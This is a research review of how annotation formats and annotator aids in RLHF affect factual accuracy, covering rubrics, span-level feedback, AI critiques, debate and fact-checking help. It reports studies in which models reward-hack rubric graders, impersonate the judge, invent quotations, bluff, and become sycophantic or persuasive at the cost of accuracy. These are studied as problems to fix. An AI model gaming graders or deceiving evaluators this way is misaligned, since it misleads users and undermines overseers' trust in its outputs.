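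| Change to the Llama models | Effect on persuasion | Effect on the share of accurate claims |
|---|---|---|
| Selecting replies for persuasion | +2.3 points | −2.2 points |
| Imitating persuasive conversations | +0.3 points | +4.9 points |

Without either change, the models shifted opinions by 7.3 points, so selection made them about a third more persuasive, with a small loss of accuracy. Imitation improved accuracy but had no clear effect on persuasion. For models that companies such as OpenAI had already trained extensively, selecting replies raised persuasion by only 0.6 points on average, perhaps because their replies varied less and left less to choose from.

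A larger difference appeared between two versions of GPT-4o. The March 2025 version was 3.5 points more persuasive than the August 2024 version, but the share of its claims that were accurate was 12.5 percentage points lower. The two probably differed mainly in their later training, but OpenAI has not disclosed what it changed, so we can't attribute these differences to human feedback.

The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training shifted opinions by 15.9 points, compared with 9.4 for the average combination. They made about 22.5 factual claims per conversation, 30.0% of them inaccurate, while the average combination made 5.6 claims with 16.0% inaccurate. That is almost seven inaccurate claims per conversation instead of about one.

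Hackenburg and colleagues found little sign that the falsehoods themselves persuaded people. When they told one model to make up information, it made more inaccurate claims but was no more persuasive. Across all the conditions, the total number of claims predicted persuasion. The most likely explanation is that people find a long list of facts convincing, and a model that makes more claims gets more of them wrong.

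If that is right, annotators could make a model less accurate by preferring answers that contain more claims without checking them all, even if they never preferred a false claim to a true one. The study can't show how strongly ordinary ratings or comparisons reward such lists, because none of the participants was judging the quality of an answer. But the annotators for HelpSteer2-Preference often wrote about how informative an answer was, and they could easily have praised one with many claims they hadn't checked.

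## Does judging accuracy separately from style help?

Asking separate questions about an answer often produces better training feedback than asking for one overall score. But a model can learn to satisfy a list of criteria while its answers become less accurate.

### Scoring the moons answers claim by claim

A developer can ask raters about each factual claim, and then about completeness and tone, so that a pleasant style doesn't hide a factual error. Answer B contains the claims that Jupiter has the most moons, that it is by far the largest planet, and that its gravity has captured more moons than any other planet's. Only the claim about size is true. Answer A contains the claims that Saturn probably has the most moons and that astronomers keep finding new ones, and both are true.

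An annotator who knows this might give these scores, which are invented:

| | Accuracy (share of claims that are true) | Completeness | Tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.00 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B | 0.33 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

If accuracy has weight $w$ and the other two criteria share the rest equally, the totals are

$$S_A = w + 0.5(1-w) \qquad\qquad S_B = \tfrac{1}{3}w + (1-w)$$

As with the earlier rubric for this question, B wins 0.78 to 0.67 if the three weights are equal, and A wins 0.75 to 0.67 if accuracy counts double, which gives it half the total weight. A overtakes B when accuracy's share of the weight, $w$, rises above about 43%.

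Even a weight of one half can fail, because adding true claims to B dilutes its errors. With six more true facts about Jupiter, seven of B's nine claims would be true, and it would win by 0.89 to 0.75. A developer could instead give a total score of zero to any answer that names the wrong planet. This rule is easy to apply when an answer has one main claim and harder when a long answer has many.

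### Marking the words that are wrong

Annotators can also point to specific errors. In *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023), annotators marked irrelevant phrases and false or unverifiable statements, and noted missing information. They could check each claim against passages supplied with the question. The researchers trained one reward model for each type of error, then trained a small language model on the weighted sum of the three rewards. The language model got its factual reward after every sentence, so it could learn which sentence was wrong.

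The same annotators also compared answers in pairs, and each task took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, they preferred the model trained on marked errors 30.5% of the time and the one trained on comparisons 24.5% of the time, and the two tied on the rest. The difference, 61 wins to 49, could easily be chance. The model trained on marked errors had a clearer lead on completeness (19.5% against 9.5%), and annotators found fewer factual errors in its answers.

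The experiment also shows that rewarding one quality more can weaken another. When Wu and colleagues raised the weight on relevance from 0.2 to 0.4, the share of sentences without a detected factual error fell from 86% to 76%, although the weight on facts stayed the same. The model had become more direct and drew less on the passages. In a separate test, removing the factual reward lowered the share from 83% to 64%. These percentages are rough because they come from the factual reward model, which matched annotators' judgments on only 78% of sentences.

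In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans*, CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues (2025) had annotators highlight what they liked and disliked in 277 answers and give reasons. The model that had written the answers then fixed one disliked passage at a time, and the researchers paired each new version with the previous one, counting the newer as the winner. Annotators took just 9% longer to mark passages and choose between two answers than to only choose (455 seconds against 419).

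In 263 comparisons by four people, the model trained on these revisions scored 1634 on Elo, a rating based on wins and losses, while a model trained on ordinary choices scored 1465. That gap implies people would prefer the first model about 73% of the time, but the margin of error runs from almost no difference to a much larger one. The researchers didn't test revisions made without the annotators' marks, so trying again may explain some of the gain. Annotators hardly ever marked the same passages, and no one checked whether the trained model was more accurate.

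A newer method does target factual errors. In *BALTO*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) had an AI model check each claim in an answer against a reference document and find the few words responsible for any error. For example, in the claim "total revenue declined by 11.4% in 2024", only the number might be wrong. In one set of financial answers, unsupported tokens made up an average of 2.8% of the text, so a penalty on the whole answer would fall mostly on words that were fine.

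If an answer has $N^-$ wrong tokens and $N^+$ tokens in supported claims, the training signal for each token is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} -1 & \text{if the token is wrong} \\ N^-/N^+ & \text{if it belongs to a supported claim} \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

If an answer has two wrong tokens and ten supported ones, each supported token gets +0.2, so the rewards balance the penalties. Penalties alone could teach the model to say less, while a fixed bonus for every supported token could teach it to pad its answers with safe facts. An answer without errors gets no signal, which removes the incentive to pad.

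Li and colleagues trained two models with 4 and 8 billion parameters and tested them on three benchmarks. The share of content supported by the documents averaged 3.1 percentage points higher than with the best competing method. The experiment shows that precise feedback helps when the checker has a document containing the truth, but human annotators often have no such document.

### Turning a checklist into a reward

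A rubric or checklist can name the facts that a good answer to a particular question should contain. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, had language models write 7 to 20 criteria for each of about 40,000 medical and scientific questions, based on reference answers. One way to turn them into a reward is

$$r = \frac{\sum_j w_j c_j}{\sum_j w_j}$$

where $c_j$ is 1 if the answer meets criterion $j$ and 0 if it doesn't. The weight $w_j$ is 1.0 for an essential criterion, 0.7 for an important one, 0.3 for an optional one and 0.9 for avoiding a known pitfall.

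One of their questions asks how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with dangerously acidic blood in the first four hours. A standard formula gives 780 units for a full correction, but correcting that fast is risky, so the reference answer recommends about 150. The table applies the rubric to two invented answers, one that recommends all 780 units and shows its work, and another that recommends 150 and briefly explains why.

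| Criterion | Weight | 780 units, with calculation | 150 units, briefly explained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applies the right formula | 1.0 | Yes | No |
| Recommends about 150 units | 1.0 | No | Yes |
| Explains why a partial correction is safer | 0.7 | No | Yes |
| Shows the calculation, then notes the safer dose | 0.7 | Half | No |
| Uses the patient's data correctly | 0.7 | Yes | No |
| Says the case is severe and needs caution | 0.3 | Half | No |
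| Avoids giving the full dose without a warning | 0.9 | No | Yes |

A strict grader gives no credit for half-met criteria, so the safe answer scores higher than the dangerous one, 0.49 to 0.32. A lenient grader gives full credit for them, which raises the dangerous answer's score to 0.51, above the safe answer's.

In the researchers' experiments, the rubric worked best overall when the AI judge read the whole list and then gave a single score from 1 to 10. The list may therefore help mainly by giving the judge things to look for, rather than by separating the scores. The table shows how models trained with different rewards scored on 1,000 conversations from HealthBench, a medical test that an AI judge grades with rubrics written by physicians.

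| Feedback from the AI judge | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| One overall score | 23.9% |
| One overall score, with a reference answer | 31.7% |
| Rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| Rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Rubric written by physicians | 34.8% |

Giving the judge a reference answer added 7.8 points even without a rubric, and turning that answer into a rubric added another 4.2, so much of the benefit came from giving the judge better information. The test also resembles the training, since both use rubrics. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions with known answers, rubrics improved accuracy by up to 7% in relative terms compared with a single overall score.

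*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (Viswanathan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) provides a cleaner comparison because the same AI judge scored answers with and without a checklist. A language model wrote each checklist by looking at several answers of varying quality and listing the ways they could fail. The judge scored each answer from 0 to 100 on every item, helped by a program when an item could be checked exactly, such as a required keyword. The researchers then paired answers that had higher weighted average scores with answers that had lower ones, and trained a 7-billion-parameter model on the pairs with direct preference optimization.

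| Feedback used in training | InFoBench | Arena-Hard | AlpacaEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 78.1 | 51.3 | 33.5 |
| One overall score | 76.1 | 51.0 | 28.8 |
| Average of four fixed qualities | 80.0 | 52.8 | 33.7 |
| Checklist for each prompt | 84.1 | 54.6 | 36.2 |
| Skywork reward model | 82.0 | 55.1 | 44.8 |

InFoBench measures how many of a prompt's requirements an answer meets, while Arena-Hard and AlpacaEval measure how often an AI judge prefers the model's answers to GPT-4's. Scoring four fixed qualities, including truthfulness and honesty, helped a little on all three tests, and using a checklist for each prompt helped more. The Skywork reward model was better on Arena-Hard and much better on AlpacaEval, but it lowered scores on two other tests of following instructions. Only the checklist feedback improved scores on all five tests. None of the five was mainly a test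 of factual accuracy.

JudgmentBench, where lawyers' rubric scores barely tracked the intended quality, trained no model, so its poor result for rubrics doesn't contradict these gains.

### When the accuracy score measures style

Annotators may let style influence their accuracy ratings even when they rate the two separately. *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs* (2024) describes the halo effect, which the psychologist Edward Thorndike identified in 1920. This is the tendency for a general impression to influence people's judgments of particular qualities, even when they have enough evidence to judge each quality separately. *ConSiDERS-The-Human Evaluation Framework* (2024) applies this to AI-written text and warns that evaluators may mistake fluency for truthfulness.

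The halo effect may help explain why Hosking and colleagues' annotators missed so many errors in authoritative answers. If annotators give B a high accuracy score because it sounds expert, weighting accuracy more heavily makes the problem worse.

One score can also influence another when the judge is an AI. *Large Language Models are Inconsistent and Biased Evaluators* (2024) had GPT-3.5-Turbo score four qualities of a summary in one response. Later scores were biased toward earlier ones, and coherence scores matched experts' less well when coherence came later in the list. This may be less of a problem for stronger judges answering yes-or-no questions. In a 2026 study of medical answers described below, grading each criterion separately changed the judges' agreement with human experts by less than 1.5 percentage points.

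Annotators also can't score a claim accurately if they can't check it. *Style Over Substance* (2023) compared crowdworkers' and experts' judgments of answers with deliberately added flaws, including factual errors. The experts checked facts more carefully, though imperfectly. The crowdworkers' ratings separated the different kinds of answer much less, with Elo scores from 926 to 1086, compared with 832 to 1162 for the experts. For the moons question, annotators can check an answer against the criterion "names Saturn", but only because whoever wrote the criterion already knew the answer.

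### How models exploit rubrics

During training, the policy can also learn to write answers that the grader wrongly accepts. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured this by training a 7-billion-parameter model on medical and science questions with either a weak AI grader (GPT-4o-mini) or a stronger one (GPT-OSS-120B). At regular intervals, they looked at the criteria that the policy had newly met according to its grader. They counted the grader's judgment as wrong if GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 all rejected it.

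| Grader and subject | Agreement with the three models before training | Wrong share of new credits during training |
|---|---|---|
| Weak, medicine | 83% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| Weak, science | 76% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| Stronger, medicine | 92% | 15% to 21%, no upward trend |
| Stronger, science | 92% | 19% to 28%, no upward trend |

The grader therefore misjudged most of what the policy learned to do, even though it judged most ordinary answers correctly. In 36% of the cases where it wrongly gave credit, it accepted an answer that met only part of a criterion, as the lenient grader did in the bicarbonate example. In most of the others, it treated the answer as including something it didn't, or accepted a related point in place of the required one.

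Even the stronger grader couldn't penalize faults that the rubric left out. After training with it on the medical questions, the three judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of prompts when they used the rubrics. Without the rubrics, they preferred the original model on 78.4%. They also scored five general qualities from 1 to 7:

| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
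| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The likely cause is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, such as a fact or a warning. Only 8.6% was for avoiding faults or checking whether claims were true. The trained model's answers were almost three times as long and contained more claims, including more false ones. Rubric writers can list the facts that belong in an answer much more easily than every false statement a model might add. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) notes that a model can also satisfy some safety criteria with a stock disclaimer.

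Mahmoud and colleagues didn't test whether changing the weights would fix the problem, and AI judges made all these quality assessments. But the result casts some doubt on the gains reported for *Rubrics as Rewards*. The policy trained with the stronger grader also improved on HealthBench, from 21% to 32%, while its factual correctness fell. Criteria that reward content for being present make up 76% of HealthBench's weight, so a higher score doesn't necessarily mean more accurate answers.

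A general criterion can catch some of what a specific list misses. In early experiments, Viswanathan and colleagues found that their model sometimes wrote an overview of the answer instead of the answer, so they added a criterion to every checklist that the response should address the request directly, without excessive or irrelevant information.

Other researchers have proposed ways to study or reduce this kind of exploitation. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, gave an AI judge known biases to see when a policy started exploiting them. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) describes a method that leaves out some criteria at random at each training step, which makes any one of them harder to exploit but can't add a check for truth that the rubric lacks. *RubricArmor* (2026) instead tries to repair a rubric's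 faults before training.

### When the rubric itself rewards agreement

A tone criterion can conflict directly with accuracy. For the experiment that raised sycophancy by about 3 percentage points, Bhattacharjee and colleagues chose 20 values that seemed likely to make an AI judge favor agreement, including empathy, supportiveness and social harmony. For each value, Claude Opus wrote one rubric that emphasized it and another that emphasized its opposite. Its instructions didn't mention sycophancy, but in the rubric for social harmony, Claude told the judge to reward responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong."

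The researchers trained a separate copy of Llama 3.2 3B with each rubric. An AI grader, given the validity of the users' claims, then measured how often each copy agreed inappropriately. The average rate was 39.88% for the rubrics that emphasized the values and 36.93% for those that suppressed them, a gap of 2.95 points. Training with a neutral judge produced a rate of 37.89%, so emphasizing the values raised it by only about 2 points. The gap was positive for all 20 values and largest for supportiveness, at 5.98 points. It also grew during training, from 0.34 points after 10 steps to 1.66 after 500 and 2.95 after 1,000.

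The researchers chose the values for their likely effect, so the average gap doesn't show how much a typical rubric increases sycophancy. When they picked 20 values at random, the gaps went in both directions. A developer can still learn from the wording of the harmful rubrics. A response can meet a criterion such as "acknowledges the user's feelings" and still correct the user, but a correction may fail "validates the user's views".

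### Whose judgment should count?

Annotators also don't have the same standing on accuracy as on style, which is a philosophical reason to separate the two. *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) distinguishes three roles for annotators. In the extension model, they apply the developer's preferences to cases the developer has no time to judge, so the developer can overrule them. In the evidence model, their judgments count because they know something about the facts or about what their community thinks. In the authority model, their judgments count because they represent the public, and the developer has agreed to respect their decisions.

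Coyne recommends the evidence model for factual accuracy. A vote can't change which planet has the most moons, so a developer should choose annotators who know astronomy or can look up the answer, and a reliable source can override the majority's answer.

It seems reasonable, though, to treat users as authorities on their own tastes, because an expert can't show that preferring blunt answers is a mistake. This goes a little beyond Coyne's account, which gives authority to representative groups rather than individuals, mainly on political controversies. For a chatbot's general style, Coyne favors the extension model, because the developer owns the product and has a reputation to protect.

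An annotator who gives only one overall score can't clearly separate accuracy from taste. If the developer discards annotators who often disagree with the majority, this may remove factual mistakes, but it also removes legitimate differences in taste. Coyne therefore recommends collecting the two judgments separately, with different annotators and instructions where necessary.

The developer still has to decide how much each judgment should count, and Coyne suggests asking which of the three roles fits that decision too. Users could reasonably decide how much they value warmth compared with brevity. But their authority over taste doesn't extend to facts, so it doesn't justify letting a pleasant tone make up for naming the wrong planet.

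## Does giving annotators more help matter more than the format?

Nobody seems to have directly compared giving annotators more help with changing the feedback format. Some kinds of help make annotators more accurate, but others do nothing or mislead them. Few experiments have trained a model on the assisted judgments.

In the moons example, the annotator who missed the error favored B in every format. No format can record an error that the annotator missed, and a format may also lose some that the annotator noticed. Suppose annotators notice 27% of errors alone and 45% with help, as in the first experiment below. Even a perfect format would record only 27% of the errors without help, while a format that lost a third of the noticed errors would still record 30% with help.

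### Critiques written by AI

An AI model can read an answer and point out possible errors to the annotator. Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022), in *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, tested this at OpenAI with summaries that answered a question about a passage. People had written some of the summaries to be misleading and had tried to hide the flaw in each. Other annotators then listed all the faults they could find, either alone or with up to eight critiques from a model.

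Annotators found the hidden flaw 27% of the time alone and 45% of the time with the critiques. The people who wrote the misleading summaries judged 73% of the unassisted criticisms valid and 71% of the assisted ones. Valid criticisms rose from 0.62 to 0.96 per summary with assistance, and these figures imply that invalid ones also rose, from roughly 0.2 to 0.4. On ordinary model-written summaries, the average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 with assistance, but those summaries had no planted flaws to show whether the lower ratings were more accurate. The researchers had also told annotators to read only as much of the passage as they needed, which left more for the model to find.

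Two years later, *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) introduced CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that OpenAI trained to criticize code. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into programs that ChatGPT had written. CriticGPT caught substantially more of these bugs than other contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each program, but it also reported nonexistent bugs more often. Contractors who edited CriticGPT's critiques produced more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer nonexistent bugs than CriticGPT reported. Their reviews were no more thorough than CriticGPT's, so they seem to have contributed mainly by removing false alarms.

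The researchers also ran CriticGPT on mostly non-code ChatGPT training data that an annotator had rated "flawless". When CriticGPT reported a problem, contractors who read its critique lowered the rating substantially in 24% of cases. In a separate check without critiques, a second annotator gave a similarly low rating 6% of the time. The two figures aren't directly comparable, because the 24% covers only answers that CriticGPT had flagged. Some contractors may also have believed a false criticism, since nobody had established which answers were flawed.

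Neither project trained a policy on the assisted judgments. McAleese and colleagues say that doing so would be the ideal test but was too expensive, and they warn that critics could introduce new, consistent biases into the labels.

*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026), a more recent experiment with AI judges, shows when a critic is useful. Weaker models judged whether a stronger model's answers to programming problems and logic puzzles were correct. In the baseline, the stronger model defended its answer unopposed. The researchers then added a critic that could agree or disagree with the answer. They measured the judges' performance with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing correct and incorrect answers.

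With the main prompts, the critic raised this score by 14 to 16 points in three of the five model pairs and made no clear difference in the other two. Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement, and further rounds of argument had no measurable effect. In the three pairs that improved, the share of wrong answers that judges accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points. In the other two, the critic was about as good as the judge at recognizing errors, and the judge did much less checking of its own once it had a critique to read. The researchers did not train a policy on the verdicts.

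### Debate between two models

In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a judge picks one. The idea is that refuting a lie should be easier than telling one convincingly. Khan, Hughes and colleagues tested this in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), using questions about texts that only the debaters could read. The survey *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) reports that people answered 88% of the questions correctly after reading a debate and 60% without one.

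Much of that gain may have come from information the debaters passed on. Judges who can't see a text, like the reward models in Wen and colleagues' experiment, have little other information about it. Elasky and colleagues note that the advantage shrinks when judges can read the passage too.

Khan and colleagues also compared debate with consultancy, in which a single model argues for an answer that may be wrong. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate after debates but less accurate after consultancy. The consultant's persuasiveness improved more when it argued for a wrong answer, and it had no opponent to object.

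*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) tested debate without hiding any text. The researchers recruited 507 people for five experiments on little-known scientific and technological topics, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. About half began with a false belief about the topic. Each participant chose between a true and a false statement before and after reading arguments by Claude Opus 4.5. The researchers gave AI judges the same choice. The table shows how often the judges chose the true statement.

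| Judge and help | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| People, debate | 41.3% | 57.6% |
| People, single adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% |
| Groups of people, majority vote after debate | 43.1% | 62.5% |
| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.9% | 90.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% | 79.0% |
| Gemma-3-4B, debate | 72.3% | 47.5% |

The gain from debate in the first row is statistically significant, but the final accuracy is only 57.6%. If everyone had forgotten their false beliefs and guessed, accuracy would have risen to 50%, and that rise alone would be more than half of the gain. The percentages imply that this group had about 90 people, too few to show that 57.6% is better than guessing. The adviser also argued for the false statement half the time, so anyone who always believed the adviser would have scored 50%. The AI judges already knew most of the answers, and only GPT-5.2's gain and Gemma's loss were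 statistically significant. The researchers did not train a model on any of these judgments.

A real chatbot usually gives its best answer, which makes it harder for people to outperform. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people questions about law, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. An AI model asked directly got 75% of the questions right. People who discussed the questions with an AI model got 69% right, and those who first read its arguments for both answers got 73%. The difference between the two groups was not statistically significant, and neither group did better than the model alone.

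But when the model's direct answer was wrong, people who had read both arguments were more accurate. The researchers had not planned this analysis, but it covers the cases most relevant to persuasive errors. Showing both arguments could be useful even if it barely changes overall accuracy.

Debates can also have their own biases. In *AI Debaters are More Persuasive* (2025), when the models took turns, the debates strongly favored whichever went second. Carro and colleagues avoided this by having both models write at the same time.

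### What happens when a model trains on debate?

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained a model from Google's Gemini family on the verdicts of a weaker AI judge. The model solved math problems in one role and criticized solutions in the other. The judge read the solution and the criticism, then voted eight times on whether the final answer was correct. If it voted "correct" six times, the solver received a reward of 0.75 and the critic 0.25. The researchers had the correct answers but used them only to measure accuracy.

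Without a critic, the solver learned to exploit the judge. It wrote comments that pretended to come from the judge, used authoritative language and declared problems flawed. Its reward rose while its accuracy fell. With a critic, accuracy peaked at 74.7%, compared with 72.6% without one and 77.3% for a model trained on the correct answers. The gain in peak accuracy is small, but accuracy then stayed near the peak instead of declining. This stability is useful because a developer without the correct answers can't tell when to stop training.

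The critic also learned to exploit the judge. In early runs without a length limit, it wrote ever longer critiques and won almost every time, so the researchers limited critiques to 50 to 150 words. When they weakened the judge, the critic invented quotations and bluffed. Its instructions were to confirm correct solutions, but it received more reward when the judge rejected them, and late in training it rarely did so.

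Human annotators might resist some of these tactics and fall for others. The problems also had definite answers, and the judge decided only whether the final answer was right. Kenton and colleagues warn that judges may find it harder to tell persuasive arguments from sound ones when the questions are subjective.

### Better sources and more time

*Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) provides the clearest test of varying the help annotators get while keeping the format fixed. Annotators read sentences written by Gemini and chose a label such as "accurate", "unsupported" or "disputed". An AI fact-checker searched the web, selected quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers varied how much of the fact-checker's output annotators could see and checked the annotators' labels against those of high-quality raters.

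The study focused on 280 sentences that the fact-checker was unsure about. Annotators without its help labeled 69.3% of these correctly, compared with about 60% for the fact-checker. Showing annotators search results and selected quotations raised their accuracy to 73.3%. No other kind of help produced a statistically significant improvement. The table shows why the fact-checker's reasoning and verdict didn't help overall.

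| What annotators saw | When the AI's verdict was right | When it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI help | 71.3% correct | 61.5% correct |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% correct | 64.0% correct, no clear change |
| The same, plus reasoning and a verdict | 86% correct | Significantly worse than without help |
| Arguments for opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change |

Annotators who saw the fact-checker's full output trusted it too much. Showing annotators arguments for opposite verdicts prevented this but didn't improve accuracy, perhaps because they ignored the arguments. Annotators who saw only quotations could examine the evidence without being given a conclusion to copy.

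These benefits disappeared as annotators gained practice. Across all 1,918 sentences, annotators' accuracy without help rose from 75.1% in the first round to 82.7% in a later one. By then, quotations made no significant difference on the difficult sentences, and showing the full output with a confidence score made annotators less accurate. Some of the improvement may have come from less accurate people dropping out, but training annotators could be as useful as giving them an assistant.

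Jain and colleagues also combined AI and human judgments, using the AI's verdict when it was confident and a majority vote of people otherwise. This was correct for 89.3% of sentences, compared with 87.7% for the AI alone, and reached 91.3% when people had quotations. But the people with quotations took part later and may have had more practice. In the final round, the combination reached 90.3% without any help for the annotators, so practice may explain about half of the gain from 89.3% to 91.3%. The study did not train a policy on the labels.

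Annotators who start with the wrong answer can become surer of it when they have more time for research. In a second study by Recchia and colleagues, 106 freelancers each answered 48 questions in the same specialist subjects. They saw GPT-4's answer, which was right 75% of the time, then spent about 20 minutes researching the question online. Half also got a list of points to check, written by GPT-4. Those with the list got 73% right and those without it got 74%.

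After their research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer even when it was wrong, including people who could earn a $15 bonus for each correct answer. They may have found support for one of its claims and taken that as support for its conclusion. Ten others researched the questions without seeing an AI answer and also got 73% right, and two of them scored higher than all 106 people in the main study. Ten people are too few for a firm conclusion, and the researchers had not assigned them at random, but a developer could test whether annotators do better if they research a question before seeing the model's answer.

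Neither study gave some people more time than others for the same task, so the effect of time alone remains unclear.

### Judging advice after seeing its consequences

Some errors become obvious only after someone acts on an answer. *RLHS* (2025) describes a way to account for such errors in training without waiting for real consequences. The model gives advice, a simulation shows what might happen next, and an evaluator judges the advice after seeing that outcome. The developer then trains the model on these judgments instead of immediate reactions.

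For example, suppose a shopping assistant says a camera is waterproof when it isn't. A customer may like the answer at first. If the simulation then shows the camera failing in the rain, the customer has a reason to reject the answer. The customer can give the same kind of feedback both times, but has more information the second time.

*RLHS* tested the method in three simulated advice tasks and in experiments with people. The method significantly improved utility, meaning how well the advice served users, compared with training on immediate feedback, and users remained highly satisfied. The models also improved somewhat on tasks outside their training. Utility differs from factual accuracy, but a false claim that leads to a bad decision should often lower both.

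The simulation has to predict the consequences correctly. A simple one may work for a purchase but miss the long-term effects of quitting a job, and the paper acknowledges that complex cases would need a more adaptive simulation. A simulation can also repeat the original error. Someone who answers "Jupiter" in a quiz should lose the point, but a simulator with the same error would award it, giving the evaluator even more reason to approve the answer.

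### Has anyone varied both format and help?

To compare the two effects, researchers would have to test each format with and without the same help. No study seems to have done this with human annotators. Comparing results across studies isn't a good substitute. Lawyers in JudgmentBench favored the higher-level answer 12.7 percentage points more often when comparing answers than when using rubrics, and quotations improved fact-checking by 4 points in another study, but the two studies used different tasks, annotators and standards of correctness.

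Saunders and colleagues came close to testing this because they also gave critiques to people who were comparing two answers. Judged against the combined judgment of five unassisted people, human-written critiques significantly improved accuracy, while model-written critiques produced only a small improvement that could have been noise. They abandoned the test because it required too much labeling. Its results also aren't comparable with the number of hidden flaws people found in single summaries.

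Kenton and colleagues tested three of the four necessary combinations with an AI judge:

| What the judge did | Without a critic | With a critic |
|---|---|---|
| Decided whether one answer was correct | The model learned to exploit the judge | The judge remained reliable for much longer |
| Chose the better of two answers | The model exploited the judge even faster | Not tested |

The researchers had hoped that seeing a correct solution would make a wrong one less convincing, but the judge chose partly on factors other than correctness. In this experiment, adding a critic worked and switching to comparisons made things worse. The experiment didn't combine comparisons with a critic, so we can't tell whether a critic would have fixed the problem there too.

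A study could randomly assign people to rate or compare the same answers, with or without quotations from reliable sources, and count how often they favor a tempting wrong answer. The results might not show that either the format or the help always matters more. Suppose the quotations reduced these mistakes from 40% to 25% for ratings and from 30% to 25% for comparisons. Switching from ratings to comparisons would then prevent 10 mistakes per hundred judgments without quotations and none with them, while adding quotations would prevent 15 for ratings and 5 for comparisons.
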